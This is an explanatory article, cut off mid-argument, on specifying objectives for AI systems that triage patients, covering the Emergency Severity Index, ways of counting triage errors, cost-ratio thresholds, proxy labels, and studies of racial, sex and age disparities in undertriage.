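# Specifying objectives for AI that allocates scarce clinical attention

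## What does it mean to set an objective for a system that decides who is seen first?

Triage is the sorting of patients by how soon they need care when staff cannot see everyone at once. For most of its history, surgeons or nurses have done this by following a rule, but software now does some of it. Basu (2026), in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, lists emergency departments, nurse lines, patient portals and late-night chatbots as places where an algorithm's first estimate of urgency can determine whether someone reaches a clinician quickly or waits unseen in an inbox. The objective of such a system is what its developers trained it to predict, together with what its operator then manages it towards.

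The scarce resource is nearly always a clinician's time. In an emergency department, it is a place in the queue for a bed and a doctor. On a nurse line or a portal, it is how soon a nurse calls back. On a hospital ward, software that monitors vital signs and laboratory results can raise an alert, and the scarce resource is the nurse or doctor who goes to the bedside to check. A health plan may use a risk score to fill a fixed number of slots in a care programme, such as one that assigns a nurse to people with several chronic illnesses. An emergency patient who is ranked low sits in a waiting room and can complain, but a health plan member who is ranked low may never learn that they were ranked.

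In *Triage in Medicine, Part I*, Iserson and Moskop (2007) reserve the word "triage" for cases where resources are at least modestly scarce and a health worker briefly examines each patient and applies an established plan. When a health plan scores its members, nobody examines them, so this is triage only in a looser sense. Iserson and Moskop also distinguish triage from triage planning, in which people write the plan and choose to use it long before the patient arrives. Software moves much more of the decision into the triage plan, which contains the objective.

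### The Emergency Severity Index

American emergency departments usually triage patients with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least). Two emergency physicians developed the idea in 1998, and the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) cites a count in which 94% of US departments used it. To assign a level, the nurse works through up to four questions in order.

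A. Does this patient need a lifesaving intervention now? If so, the patient is level 1. Lifesaving interventions include intubation, defibrillation, a blood transfusion and adrenaline for anaphylaxis. A scan does not count, even for a stroke, because it is diagnostic. The level also does not depend on whether the patient will be admitted. Someone with dangerously low blood sugar is level 1, even though they may recover and go home from the emergency department.

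B. Is this a high-risk situation, or is the patient newly confused, lethargic or disoriented, or in severe pain or distress? If so, the patient is assigned level 2. High-risk situations include chest pain that looks cardiac, signs of a stroke, and fever in someone on chemotherapy. Severe pain from kidney stones or a sickle cell crisis also qualifies, but a pain score is not enough by itself. A patient with an injured limb, intact nerves and circulation, and pain of ten out of ten can wait after getting ice and perhaps a painkiller.

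C. How many resources will this patient need? A patient who needs two or more is assigned level 3, one who needs a single resource is level 4, and one who needs none is level 5. The nurse counts types of resource, not individual items, so a blood count and an electrolyte panel count as one resource (laboratory tests), while a blood count and a chest X-ray count as two. Intravenous fluids, injected drugs and specialist consultations count, but tablets, prescriptions, splints and crutches do not.

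D. Are the vital signs in the danger zone? If an adult has a heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92%, the nurse must reconsider the level.

Levels 1 and 2 therefore depend on how much danger the patient is in. Step C depends instead on what the department expects to do for the patient. For example, the handbook puts a healthy 19-year-old with a sore throat at level 4 because a throat culture counts as one resource. According to a footnote, the same patient with the same sore throat would be level 5 in a department that does not routinely take cultures.

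At step D, the nurse checks again for danger. A 28-year-old with abdominal pain initially looks like a level 3, but the nurse finds a heart rate of 120 and low blood pressure and learns that her last period was eight weeks ago. Together these suggest a ruptured ectopic pregnancy, so the nurse moves her to level 2. The step leaves room for judgement, so another patient with abdominal pain, a heart rate of 102 and otherwise normal readings stays at level 3.

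The resource count serves a sensible purpose, sending stable patients to the right part of the department, but the resulting number also sets their priority. Hinson and Levin, who have a royalty interest in a competing tool, write in ACEP Now (2023), an emergency physicians' magazine, that 50 to 70% of emergency patients are assigned to level 3, where waits are long and the scale gives little weight to the risk of a bad outcome. They imagine a healthy 20-year-old and a 70-year-old with diabetes and high blood pressure, both with chest pain and similar vital signs, waiting at level 3 with identical priority. The example is a bit unfair to the ESI, since a nurse who suspects a heart problem should have stopped at step B. But if the nurse did not suspect one, the scale has no further way to put the older patient first. Unlike the Australian, Canadian and Manchester scales, the ESI sets no target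 time for seeing a doctor, so level 3 gives patients a place in the order but no maximum wait.

### Counting the errors

A triage decision can err through undertriage, which gives a patient a lower priority than their condition warrants, or overtriage, which gives a higher one. In a hypothetical department, 20 of 1,000 arrivals need immediate care. The department's triage scale flags 13 of those 20 as urgent, along with 150 other people.

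| | Need immediate care | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 13 | 150 | 163 |
| Not flagged | 7 | 830 | 837 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The scale has undertriaged 7 people and overtriaged 150. Its sensitivity, the share of patients needing urgent care that it flags, is 13 out of 20, or 65%. The 7 missed patients are 35% of those who need urgent care but only 0.7% of arrivals, so anyone comparing undertriage rates has to check the denominator first. Overall accuracy is misleading here because a scale that flagged nobody would be right about 980 people in 1,000, compared with 843 for this one.

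Overtriage also does harm, because the 150 compete with the 13 for the same staff. *Accuracy and Timeliness of Prehospital Global Triage System Protocols in Mass Disasters*, a review of disaster triage, describes how people die both when excessive overtriage floods the facilities that receive casualties and when undertriage delays care for the sickest.

Many models produce a probability instead of a flag, which calls for two further measures. One is calibration, which is how closely the predicted probabilities match the rates at which the outcome occurs. If a model gave each of the 163 flagged patients an 8% chance of needing immediate care, it would be well calibrated for them, since 13 of the 163, or 8%, needed it. If it gave each of them a 30% chance, it would predict about 49 emergencies when there were 13.

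The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the outcome higher than a random patient without it, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The example has 20 × 980 = 19,600 pairs of one patient with the outcome and one without. The scale orders 10,790 of them correctly, orders 1,050 incorrectly and ties 7,760, for an AUC of about 0.75. The AUC depends only on order, so changing the 8% to 30% would not affect it, and a model that ranks patients well can still badly mislead a nurse who takes its percentages literally.

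All of these figures depend on the 20, and deciding who belongs in that group requires a standard of true need. Grossmann, Zumbrunn and colleagues (2014), in *Undertriage in Older Emergency Department Patients*, had two triage experts review each case, agree on a level, and treat any departure from it as the nurse's error. Other researchers use what happened to the patient next, such as a lifesaving intervention, critical care or death. These standards can classify the same patient differently, so a published undertriage rate depends partly on which one the study used.

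### Where the objective gets set

An objective specification states in full what a system should achieve. For an allocation model, it consists of a label, a weight for each kind of error, a decision rule, and limits on how far anyone may optimize the measure that managers monitor after launch. Different people often set these parts at different times, and some are never chosen deliberately.

The label is the recorded outcome that developers train the model to predict. Nobody can measure need directly, and no hospital database records it, so the label is always a measurable proxy. Johns Hopkins, for instance, replaced the ESI in 2017 with a machine-learning tool that Hinson and Levin helped to build. Beckman Coulter, which sells the commercial version as TriageGO, says it estimates the risk of critical care, an emergency procedure and hospitalisation. All three outcomes are things that clinicians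 did to patients, so they only approximate how sick the patients were.

The cost of each error decides how cautious the system is. Suppose that failing to flag a patient in danger does *U* units of harm, and flagging one who could have waited does *O* units. If a patient's probability of needing immediate care is *p*, flagging is worthwhile when *pU* is greater than (1 − *p*)*O*, that is, when

*p* > *O* / (*O* + *U*).

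Suppose a calibrated model gives the 163 patients in the example 8% each and the other 837 about 0.8% each. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is about 2% and the model flags the 163. At 10 times the cut-off rises to 9% and it flags nobody; at 200 times it falls to 0.5% and everyone in the building is urgent. The predictions are identical in all three cases. A team that never discusses the ratio has still chosen one, because flagging exactly those 163 people makes sense only if a miss is somewhere between about 12 and 119 times as bad as a false alarm. (The algebra treats *O* as fixed. In a crowded department each extra flag delays the people already flagged, so the real *O* goes up with the queue.)

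The decision rule turns scores into actions. Under a threshold, everyone above the cut-off gets the call or the bedside check, however many there are. Under a ranking rule, staff start with the highest score and work down until time or slots run out. A care programme with 100 places takes the 100 highest scores whether the last person accepted has a risk of 40% or 4%, so the budget implicitly sets the ratio of harms. Emergency departments mostly mix the two rules. They sort patients into bands, and Iserson and Moskop note that the less urgent are usually seen in order of arrival.

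Managers also track median wait, length of stay, and the share of patients who give up and leave, and staff respond to these figures. The Emergency Nurses Association calls it dangerous for colleagues to press a triage nurse to downgrade a patient because the department is crowded or short of staff. It also tells nurses not to use ESI levels to manipulate figures such as the time from arrival to an electrocardiogram. In the 2023 edition, it dropped two questions from step B because nurses in crowded departments had been assigning levels by the beds available. Nurses can notice this pressure and resist it, but in software it can be built in as a setting. Hinson and Levin consider it an advantage of AI triage that each hospital can adapt the algorithm to its own "operational objectives", but whether that is harmless depends on the objectives.

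The parts can fail separately.

- With a good label and a bad cost ratio, a model may predict deterioration very well and still flag almost nobody, because its developers counted a miss and a false alarm as equally bad.
- With a careful cost ratio and a bad label, a hospital may weight misses fifty to one and be weighting missed *admissions*, so that the patient with anaphylaxis who recovers and goes home counts as someone who could have waited.
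- With both of those right and a bad rule, a nurse line may flag the correct callers and then ring them back in the order they phoned, leaving a caller at 60% risk behind one at 8%.
- With all three right and a bad measure, managers who watch only the median wait will see it improve when staff clear the quick cases first.
- And a hospital may watch the right thing, such as deaths among patients it ranked low, while the model underneath predicts next year's cost.

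A good AUC rules out none of these, since it describes only how well the scores rank patients on the label that somebody picked.

### Priority by need

Calling any of these parts wrong assumes that priority should follow clinical need, meaning how much a patient's health requires prompt attention. The usual source for that standard is Dominique-Jean Larrey, chief surgeon of Napoleon's Imperial Guard. In *Mémoires de chirurgie militaire, et campagnes* (1812), he told surgeons always to begin with the most dangerously wounded, "without regard to rank or distinctions". He argued that the less badly hurt can wait because their lives are not at risk, while the horribly mutilated will die within hours, or by the next day at best, without prompt treatment.

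Basu takes the clause about rank to be the real innovation, and it is the part that people quote, but the surrounding passage is about who could reach a surgeon. Larrey was writing about the battle of Jena in 1806 (Iserson and Moskop place the rule in the Russian campaign of 1812, but it appears in the chapter on Saxony and Prussia). A commander had kept Larrey away from the field, and he received reports that the gravest wounds had gone undressed until some time after the battle. Either the ambulances were too far off, or lightly wounded men who could still walk had taken up the surgeons' entire first day. Rank need not have played any part, since the surgeons treated whoever was able to reach them. Larrey's remedy was partly a rule and partly logistics, with ambulances close to the line and a single collecting point for everyone who needed an operation. The logistics may be the more useful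 part for a modern queue, since the patients who get through first to a portal or a nurse line are also those best able to reach it.

The standard has since become official doctrine. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), only medical reasons authorise priority in treatment in the law of war. Under the World Medical Association's 1994 statement on disasters, quoted in *Ethical Dilemmas in Disaster Medicine*, physicians should consider only medical status when they select patients who may be saved.

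Limiting the choice to medical reasons still leaves open which medical facts should count. For disasters, the World Medical Association's statement, as Iserson and Moskop report it, puts first the patients who are in immediate danger but can be saved, and gives no priority to those whom nobody can save in the circumstances. That is not quite Larrey's rule, which surgeons had begun to depart from early on. In 1846 the British naval surgeon John Wilson wanted to defer both slight wounds and those that would probably prove fatal whatever anyone did. A surgical manual of the First World War went further and let an urgent, treatable case wait if it would use up the time that could save a dozen others. Larrey could simply say "most dangerously wounded" because, for a man who will die tonight without an amputation and probably live with one, the severity of the injury, the risk of death and the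 benefit of treatment are all reasons to treat him early. For many patients in a waiting room, these three criteria would give different priorities, and whoever picks the label has to choose between them.

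## Whom do today's triage scales undertriage?

The largest audit of the Emergency Severity Index is *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023). It compared the triage level nurses assigned with the care patients went on to receive, using 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente Northern California emergency departments between 2016 and 2020. Kaiser runs both hospitals and a health plan, so it has long medical histories for most of the people who arrive at its emergency departments. The nurses were using version 4, which the current edition replaced in 2023.

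Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses agreed on a list of treatments that mark a critical illness, and graded them. The top grade is for lifesaving steps within an hour of arrival, such as a breathing tube, a transfusion, or a transfer straight to intensive care or an operating theatre. The second grade covers the same steps later in the visit, as well as certain urgent drugs, mask ventilation and injected psychiatric drugs. A patient at level 2 counts as undertriaged after any top-grade treatment, and a patient at level 3 after any treatment from the top two grades. A patient at level 4 or 5 counts as undertriaged if they are admitted to hospital or use more types of resources than the level allows. Overtriage is judged almost entirely by resources, and anyone at level 2 or 3 who used fewer than two types counts as overtriaged. Pairs of clinicians who reviewed 200 charts without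 seeing the computed verdicts agreed with 96% of those verdicts.

By this measure, nurses undertriaged 3.3% of visits and overtriaged 28.9%. The scale's sensitivity was 65.9% among patients who received a treatment from the top two grades, so about a third of these critically ill patients had been assigned level 3 or a less urgent level. These undertriaged patients included stroke patients at level 4 who needed clot-dissolving drugs and patients in septic shock at level 3 who ended up on a ventilator.

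Some of the numbers make the scale look worse than it is. Sax and colleagues think that about two-thirds of the undertriaged visits matter less clinically, for example a level 4 patient who turned out to need two kinds of test. Of the roughly 28,000 patients who received a top-grade treatment, 61% count as undertriaged, but most of those were assigned level 2, one step too low and still near the front of the queue. Only 14% were assigned level 3 or below.

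Among level 3 patients counted as undertriaged because they were given an urgent drug, about half had received concentrated dextrose, the injection for dangerously low blood sugar. Just over half of those were taking insulin or a sulfonylurea (a tablet that lowers blood sugar), and a nurse with their pharmacy records would have known they were at risk. But some of these patients may have had normal blood sugar at triage that fell while they waited for hours without food, and the audit cannot fully distinguish patients the nurse misjudged from those who got worse later.

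The relative risks below are adjusted for hospital, vital signs and the other characteristics in the model. A relative risk of 1.30 means the risk is 30% higher than in the comparison group.

| Patients | Compared with | Undertriage | Overtriage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | White | 1.18 | 1.05 |
| Hispanic | White | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Women | Men | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Aged 80 or over | Aged 18 to 29 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
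| Taking insulin or a sulfonylurea | Not taking either | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| Heavy burden of chronic illness | Light burden | 1.22 | 0.83 |
| In intensive care in the past 30 days | Not | 1.37 | 0.96 |
| Arrived by ambulance | Did not | 1.09 | 0.68 |

In the clinical rows, nurses more often undertriaged and less often overtriaged patients who took diabetes drugs, had a chronic illness or had recently been in intensive care. We would expect this pattern if nurses generally rated these patients' urgency somewhat too low. It also fits the design of the scale, which takes medical history into account only through the nurse's judgement at step B.

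Black patients, by contrast, had higher rates of both undertriage and overtriage. Before adjustment, nurses undertriaged 4.0% of Black patients' visits, compared with 3.1% of White patients', and overtriaged 35%, compared with 26%. If nurses simply required stronger evidence before rating a Black patient urgent, undertriage would rise and overtriage would fall. Higher rates of both suggest that the assigned level predicts less accurately what care Black patients go on to receive, which could reflect a fault in the triage or in the care. The undertriage gap was widest between Black men and White women, with Black men 41% more likely to be undertriaged.

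### Children

Children fared worse at the same 21 departments. *Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2024) examined about a million visits and found that nurses triaged 34.1% correctly, overtriaged 58.5% and undertriaged 7.4%. The undertriage rate is not directly comparable with the 3.3% for adults, because a separate panel chose the events that mark a sick child. These include a lumbar puncture, two doses of a common asthma drug and suicidality as the main complaint, according to MDedge's *How Common Is Pediatric Emergency Mistriage?* Undertriage was more common among boys, children aged six or over, those with other illnesses and those who came by ambulance. It was also more common among Asian, Black and Hispanic children than among White children.

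At one children's trauma centre, the result on race was nearly the reverse. *Race, ethnicity, and language association with Undertriage in Pediatric emergency medicine* (Berkowitz, McCollum and Chamberlain, 2025) counted children as undertriaged if they were assigned level 4 or 5 and then were admitted or needed oxygen, a nebuliser or intravenous drugs. White children had about twice the adjusted odds of undertriage that Black children had, and Hispanic children had 1.7 times the odds. The study covers only one hospital, and its definition misses children placed at level 3 who belonged at level 2. Still, differences this large count against the assumption that racial disparities run in the same direction in every department.

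On language the paediatric studies agree better. Berkowitz and colleagues found 1.6 times the odds of undertriage when the family preferred Spanish. Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department*, found 1.3 times the odds among children with mental and behavioural health problems, and they point to clinicians who do not call a professional interpreter as a likely cause. (Adults whose first language was not English had a slightly *lower* risk in the Kaiser audit, 0.95, so this may be a problem with taking a history from a parent.)

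The overtriage rate in Hoffmann and colleagues' study depends heavily on how they defined appropriate triage. Of 74,564 visits by children aged 5 to 17 to 15 departments from 2021 to 2023, they classified 57% as overtriaged and 8.5% as undertriaged. Nurses had put more than four-fifths of the children at level 2, as the ESI handbook instructs when a child is a danger to themselves or others. But Hoffmann and colleagues counted level 2 as appropriate only if the child had an abnormal vital sign, a severe pain score or reduced consciousness, or was given an emergency drug. A suicidal fifteen-year-old with a normal pulse whom staff watched and talked to therefore counts as overtriaged, although the nurse followed the handbook. They acknowledge that their data did not record dangerousness. The 57% is better read as a sign that the scale puts most of these children in one band, which leaves nurses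 to rank them by some other means.

In the same study, the raw undertriage rates were almost identical for Hispanic (8.1%), Black (8.3%) and White (8.5%) children. After adjustment for hospital, age, time of arrival and other factors, however, the odds of undertriage were 1.46 times as high for Hispanic children and 1.28 times as high for Black children as for White children. This could happen if Black and Hispanic children more often go to departments where undertriage is rarer, but are undertriaged more often than White children within each department. The odds also compare undertriage only with appropriate triage, leaving out overtriaged children. Nurses undertriaged 6.5% of the youngest group, aged five to nine, and 8.6% of those aged 10 to 14, yet the younger children's adjusted odds were nearly double because so few of them counted as appropriately triaged.

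The list of emergency drugs is also a problem because it includes injections used to restrain patients. If staff sedate a child by injection within an hour of arrival, the child counts as undertriaged at any level less urgent than 1. If staff were quicker to restrain Black children than White children who behave the same way, that bias would appear in the audit as undertriage of Black children. The adult Kaiser audit has a milder version of this problem because it counts an injected psychiatric drug as a second-grade treatment, which may explain some of the excess among young men and among Black patients.

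### Taking the care out of the comparison

One way to avoid this problem is to ignore what happened after triage. Romero Milà, Coggan and colleagues (2026) wrote the ESI's rules as computer code and ran it on 1.4 million encounters at four emergency departments. This gave every patient a level that did not depend on the nurse's opinion or the doctor's later orders. They then compared matched patients and found the largest disparities among those whom the rules rated less urgent.

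That pattern makes sense, because a patient who has stopped breathing is level 1 no matter who does the triage, while steps C and D involve guesswork that leaves more room for a patient's race or manner to affect the decision. The method is limited because the code can use only recorded facts. If a nurse moved a man up because he was grey and sweating but didn't record it, the data would make it look as though she had favoured him for no reason.

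*Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities* (2026), a conference abstract, describes an experiment that filmed four triage cases three times each, with a White, a Black and a Hispanic actor playing the same case. Each nurse saw one randomly chosen version of each case and assigned a triage level. The correct level came from the handbook. Nurses undertriaged the Hispanic actors in 24% of cases, the Black actors in 22% and the White actors in 18%, raw differences that could easily be due to chance. After adjustment, the odds of undertriage were 1.68 times as high for Hispanic actors as for White actors, with a confidence interval that starts at 1.002, and 1.53 times as high for Black actors, with an interval that includes 1, meaning no difference.

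The cleanest design has given the weakest result, partly because the experiment was small, with 721 responses from 191 nurses, a quarter of those invited. A nurse filling in a survey at home is also likely to be more careful than one with thirty people in the waiting room. The direction of the result agrees with the hospital records for Black adults. For Hispanic adults, the experiment suggests a gap where the Kaiser audit found none. It seems reasonable to think that nurses' judgement contributes to the racial gap, but there is not yet a good estimate of how much.

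### Sex and age

In the Kaiser audit, women were 19% less likely than men to be undertriaged. *Uncovering Judgment Biases in Emergency Triage* (Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues, 2025), a French study, used a different method and found a difference in the opposite direction. The researchers trained language models on emergency department records to imitate nurses' decisions, then changed the patient's sex in the notes and had the models rate both versions. The female versions got less severe ratings. The gap was wider when the nurse was a woman or the patient reported more pain, and narrower when the nurse was experienced.

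*Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, measured the size of the effect. It used one language model to rewrite each record with the other sex and a second, trained on the hospital's own triage decisions, to rate both versions. The female version was 1.1 percentage points more likely to receive a less urgent level across 72,444 records from Bordeaux, and 2.2 points more likely in records from a Boston hospital. The average shift in Bordeaux was about a hundredth of one level, which Guerra-Adames and colleagues consider unlikely to matter to any individual patient. In both hospitals the effect was negligible for the most critical patients and largest at level 3, in line with the four-department study.

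Both versions describe the same illness, so the comparison holds even if men who come to hospital are sicker on average. The result still calls for caution. When the researchers changed the sex only in the text of the Bordeaux notes, the ratings became more urgent by a net 10 to 12 points, whichever way they changed it. When they changed only the sex field in the record, the ratings became less urgent in both directions, by nearly 4 points. A shift that is the same in both directions cannot be an effect of being female. It looks more like a reaction to the editing, and it is several times as large as the 1.1 points that remain when text and field change together.

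The second reason is that the nurse writes the notes. If she wrote "anxious" for a woman and "chest tightness" for a man who described the same feeling, changing the pronouns would not remove that difference, and the method would understate the bias.

Two checks support the view that the models had learned a real pattern in the records. The gap appeared in pairs from patients seen by female nurses but hardly at all in pairs from patients seen by male nurses, which random error in the model would not produce. When the group retrained the Boston model on records with all signs of sex removed, the difference between its average ratings of men and women fell from 0.033 of a level to almost nothing, with no loss of accuracy.

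The French and Californian results can both be true. The French method compares two versions of one record, while the Kaiser audit compares actual men and women, who arrive with different illnesses and may receive different treatment for the same illness. If doctors were slower to give women critical treatment, fewer women would count as undertriaged, and the 0.81 would understate women's undertriage.

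*Leveraging Machine Learning to Identify Subgroups of Misclassified Patients* (Wyatt, Markussen and colleagues, 2024) is sometimes taken as evidence that sex hardly matters. The researchers used records of about 205,000 patients in Bergen, Norway, and 305,000 in Trondheim, where nurses use two other five-level scales. They trained a model to identify which severely ill patients nurses had placed at level 3 or lower, then examined which facts about a patient contributed most to its predictions. The top factor was the department the patient was referred to, followed by time of day and age. Sex was not among the leading factors.

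In the University of Bergen's *Using AI to shed light on emergency care*, Wyatt suggests that other factors matter more in incorrect triage than gender bias, which people might assume to be the strongest. But the comparison offered there concerns overtriage in Bergen, where the data contained only seven overtriaged patients. The undertriage analysis is more reliable, with 1,579 cases in Bergen and 736 in Trondheim, although the Trondheim model had an AUC of only about 0.6 and so explained little. Ranking factors is also a poor test for bias, because sex could slightly shift every woman's triage level and still rank far below a factor such as whether the patient was bound for orthopaedics.

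In the Kaiser audit, patients over 80 had the lowest risk of undertriage of any age group. This seems to conflict with the familiar worry that nurses miss serious illness in older patients, which Grossmann and colleagues had set out to study by expert review. Perhaps nurses have learned to be careful with these patients. But the audit's definitions would also count an 84-year-old as correctly triaged if she was assigned to level 3, received no critical treatment in the emergency department, and died three days after being admitted to an ordinary ward.

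### Four yardsticks

That patient illustrates the main weakness of judging triage by the care that follows. Suppose two groups of patients each include 100 who need critical treatment, and in both groups nurses place 70 of them at level 1 or 2 and 30 at level 3. Doctors eventually recognise and treat all 30 in the first group, but in the second they recognise and treat only 15 and send the other 15 home after a single blood test. An auditor who infers need from treatment will find 30 undertriaged patients in the first group and 15 in the second, and will calculate the scale's sensitivity as 70% for the first group and 82% (70 out of 85) for the second. The 15 patients sent home were placed at level 3 but used only one resource, so they count as overtriaged under the Kaiser rules. The nurses triaged both groups equally well, but the group that received worse care afterwards appears to have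 had less undertriage and more overtriage.

Some evidence suggests that this happens along racial lines. Joseph, Landry and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Race and Ethnicity With Triage Emergency Severity Index Scores*, studied about 204,000 patients at a teaching hospital in the north-eastern United States and compared those with the same main complaint. For chest pain, White patients had an average level of 2.33 and Black patients 2.49, where a higher number is less urgent. Black patients also received less intensive work-ups, measured by billing units for doctors' effort, even among patients given level 3. Results for Hispanic patients were similar to those for Black patients on both measures. The study did not adjust for age, and the White patients were older, with a median age of 58 against 52 for Black and 49 for Hispanic patients, so some of the difference may be medically justified.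 If some of it is not, the 18% excess of undertriage among Black patients in the Kaiser audit is probably too low, and part of their excess overtriage is actually undertreatment.

Every other yardstick has its own way of going wrong.

| Yardstick | Who counts as needing urgent care | Undertriage it leaves out | Undertriage it wrongly includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care received | Patients who got critical treatment, many resources or a bed | Patients whom staff never recognised or treated too little | Patients who got treatment they did not need, or who worsened after triage |
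| Handbook rules | Patients whose recorded signs meet the written criteria | Patients in dangers that the rules ignore or nobody wrote down | Patients with an alarming reading and a harmless cause |
| Expert review | Patients whom reviewers would have ranked higher | Patients whose notes play down the illness | Patients whose danger became clear only later, if reviewers know the outcome |
| Later deterioration | Patients who soon died or needed intensive care | Patients whom treatment rescued, and those in severe pain | Patients whose decline nobody could have foreseen |

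Judging triage by handbook rules has the advantage that a doctor's later neglect cannot change the result. But an auditor who uses these rules can find only departures from the scale, not faults in the scale itself. If the rules leave Hinson and Levin's older patient with chest pain at level 3, a nurse who does the same is correct by definition. The Kaiser results suggest that a dangerous medical history is one of the main things the scale handles badly, so such audits are likely to understate undertriage for patients with that kind of history.

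The undertriage that expert review finds depends a good deal on what the reviewers know. *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index* (Hinson, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) covers 96,071 visits in Brazil. The treating physician entered a second ESI level at the end of each visit, knowing what the patient had needed and how things had turned out. Judged against those levels, nurses had undertriaged 5.8% of the patients they put at level 3 and 18.4% of those at levels 4 and 5, or about 9% of all visits. Much of that must be hindsight. A doctor who has seen a burst appendix on a scan will rate the patient as urgent, but the nurse had only a sore stomach and a normal temperature to go on. Reviewers who read only the triage note avoid hindsight, but they miss whatever the nurse failed to ask or write down.

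Wyatt and colleagues used death and intensive care within a day as outcomes because doctors' habits are less likely to distort them. These outcomes are also rare. Undertriage came to 0.8% of patients in Bergen and 0.2% in Trondheim, far below the Californian and Brazilian figures, but this doesn't show that Norwegian nurses are ten times better at triage. The Norwegian count leaves out patients with severe pain or anaphylaxis who recover after treatment. The definition of severe illness also included patients who went straight to an operating theatre, and Wyatt and colleagues concede that this would include people with broken ankles, who need prompt surgery but are in no danger of dying. Orthopaedic patients were among those most often undertriaged at both hospitals, so the study's leading finding may partly reflect injuries that weren't life-threatening.

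Overtriage rates depend even more on the definition. The rate was below 0.1% in Norway, which counted only patients who were placed in one of the top two levels and then went home from the emergency department. It was 28.9% at Kaiser, where using fewer than two types of resource was enough to count. Even within Kaiser, undertriage rates varied threefold between departments that used the same scale and definitions. Some of that variation must reflect triage, but emergency doctors can differ twofold in how readily they order tests and admit patients. When undertriage is judged by the care patients receive, nurses will appear to undertriage more in departments where doctors test and admit more readily.

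Findings deserve the most confidence when they hold under more than one method. The lower priority given to Black adults appears in both the care-based audit and a simple comparison of triage levels for the same complaint, and the filmed cases support it weakly. One method strongly supports the finding that patients with chronic illness or a recent stay in intensive care are undertriaged. The usual distortion probably does not explain this result, because doctors have little reason to give unneeded ventilators to people with long medical records. The results for women and older people change with the method, so it is too early to say whether the scale gives them too high or too low a priority.

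### What a low level costs in minutes

Undertriage affects patients mainly by delaying their care, and the average delay is short. In *Association Between Emergency Department Undertriage or Overtriage With Timeliness of Care*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2026) analyzed the 5.3 million Kaiser visits again and found that undertriaged patients with high-acuity needs waited 8 minutes longer for care than similar patients whom nurses had triaged correctly. They describe the delays as small. But an average over so many conditions can hide a few in which minutes matter, and the same group had studied three of them the year before.

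Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, found that nurses had assigned level 3 or lower to 39% of 915 patients with subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), 30% of 480 with aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery) and 16% of 4,534 with the type of heart attack that shows a characteristic pattern on an electrocardiogram (ECG). The times below are adjusted estimates, in minutes from arrival.

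| Condition and step | Correctly triaged | Undertriaged |
|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhage: order for a head scan | 12.8 | 15.2 |
| Haemorrhage: order for a drug to lower blood pressure | 85.0 | 118.3 |
| Dissection: order for a chest scan | 37.2 | 46.1 |
| Dissection: order for a beta-blocker | 30.7 | 48.3 |
| Dissection: time in the emergency department | 295 | 359 |

(The article's summary box swaps the two drug delays, giving 33 minutes for dissection and 18 for haemorrhage.) For haemorrhage, an extra two minutes before a scan is probably harmless, and the longer drug delay is hard to interpret because doctors disagree on how much it helps to lower blood pressure early. The dissection figures are more worrying. Studies that Sax and colleagues cite put the death rate at 0.5 to 2% for each hour after symptoms begin when the tear is near the heart. If that rate applied to the extra 64 minutes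 in the department, roughly one more patient would die for every 50 to 200 undertriaged. This estimate is rough because the study did not measure deaths and not every tear is near the heart. The study also counted only patients diagnosed in the emergency department, so it missed anyone sent home with the wrong diagnosis.

Undertriage made no practical difference for heart attacks, where the times to an ECG and to a blood test for heart damage differed by less than a minute. Sax and colleagues explain that all 21 departments let the triage nurse start an ECG under a fixed protocol, without waiting for a doctor. The typical patient had one ordered within five minutes whatever their triage level, so the diagnosis did not depend on their place in the queue. Some patients had also been diagnosed in the ambulance.

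The explanation is plausible, but the definition of undertriage again makes it hard to test. Under the Kaiser definitions, a heart attack patient at level 2 who reached the catheter laboratory within an hour counts as undertriaged, because that is a top-grade treatment, which calls for level 1, while one who took two hours counts as correctly triaged. The undertriaged group therefore contains many of the patients whom staff treated fastest, which would hide any delay. Sax and colleagues left out total time in the department for heart attacks for this reason, but the time to ECG must be affected too. Comparing the 731 patients at level 3 with the rest would be more informative.

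Even if the protocol fully explains the result, it would be hard to copy for the other two conditions. An ECG is quick and cheap, and 79% of the heart attack patients came in with chest pain, so nurses knew whom to test. Only 46% of the patients with subarachnoid haemorrhage had headache among their first two complaints, and only 48% of those with dissection had chest pain. A department that scanned everyone with a headache would spend much of its scanner time on patients with migraine and would still miss more than half of the haemorrhages.

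## Why can a convenient outcome teach a model the wrong priority?

An auditor who infers need from treatment will overlook patients whom doctors wrongly sent home. If developers train a model on the same records, those patients become examples of people who did not need urgent care, and the model will give low scores to similar patients who arrive later. This can happen even when the model is very accurate, because it predicts who gets treated rather than who needs treatment.

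Write *X* for everything in a patient's record, *N* for clinical need and *Y* for the label. Standard training pushes a model's score towards E[*Y* | *X*], the average value of the label among patients with that record. The hospital wants to rank patients by E[*N* | *X*], their average need. To see when the two rankings differ, suppose that *N* is 1 for a patient who is ill and 0 for one who is not, and that only ill patients can get the label. Then

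P(*Y* = 1 | *X*) = P(*N* = 1 | *X*) × *c*(*X*),

where *c*(*X*) is the share of ill patients with that record whose illness leads to the label. If *c* is 60% for everyone, all the scores are too low by the same factor but the order is right. If *c* varies between patients, and the record contains any hint of how, the scores will reflect that variation as well as illness.

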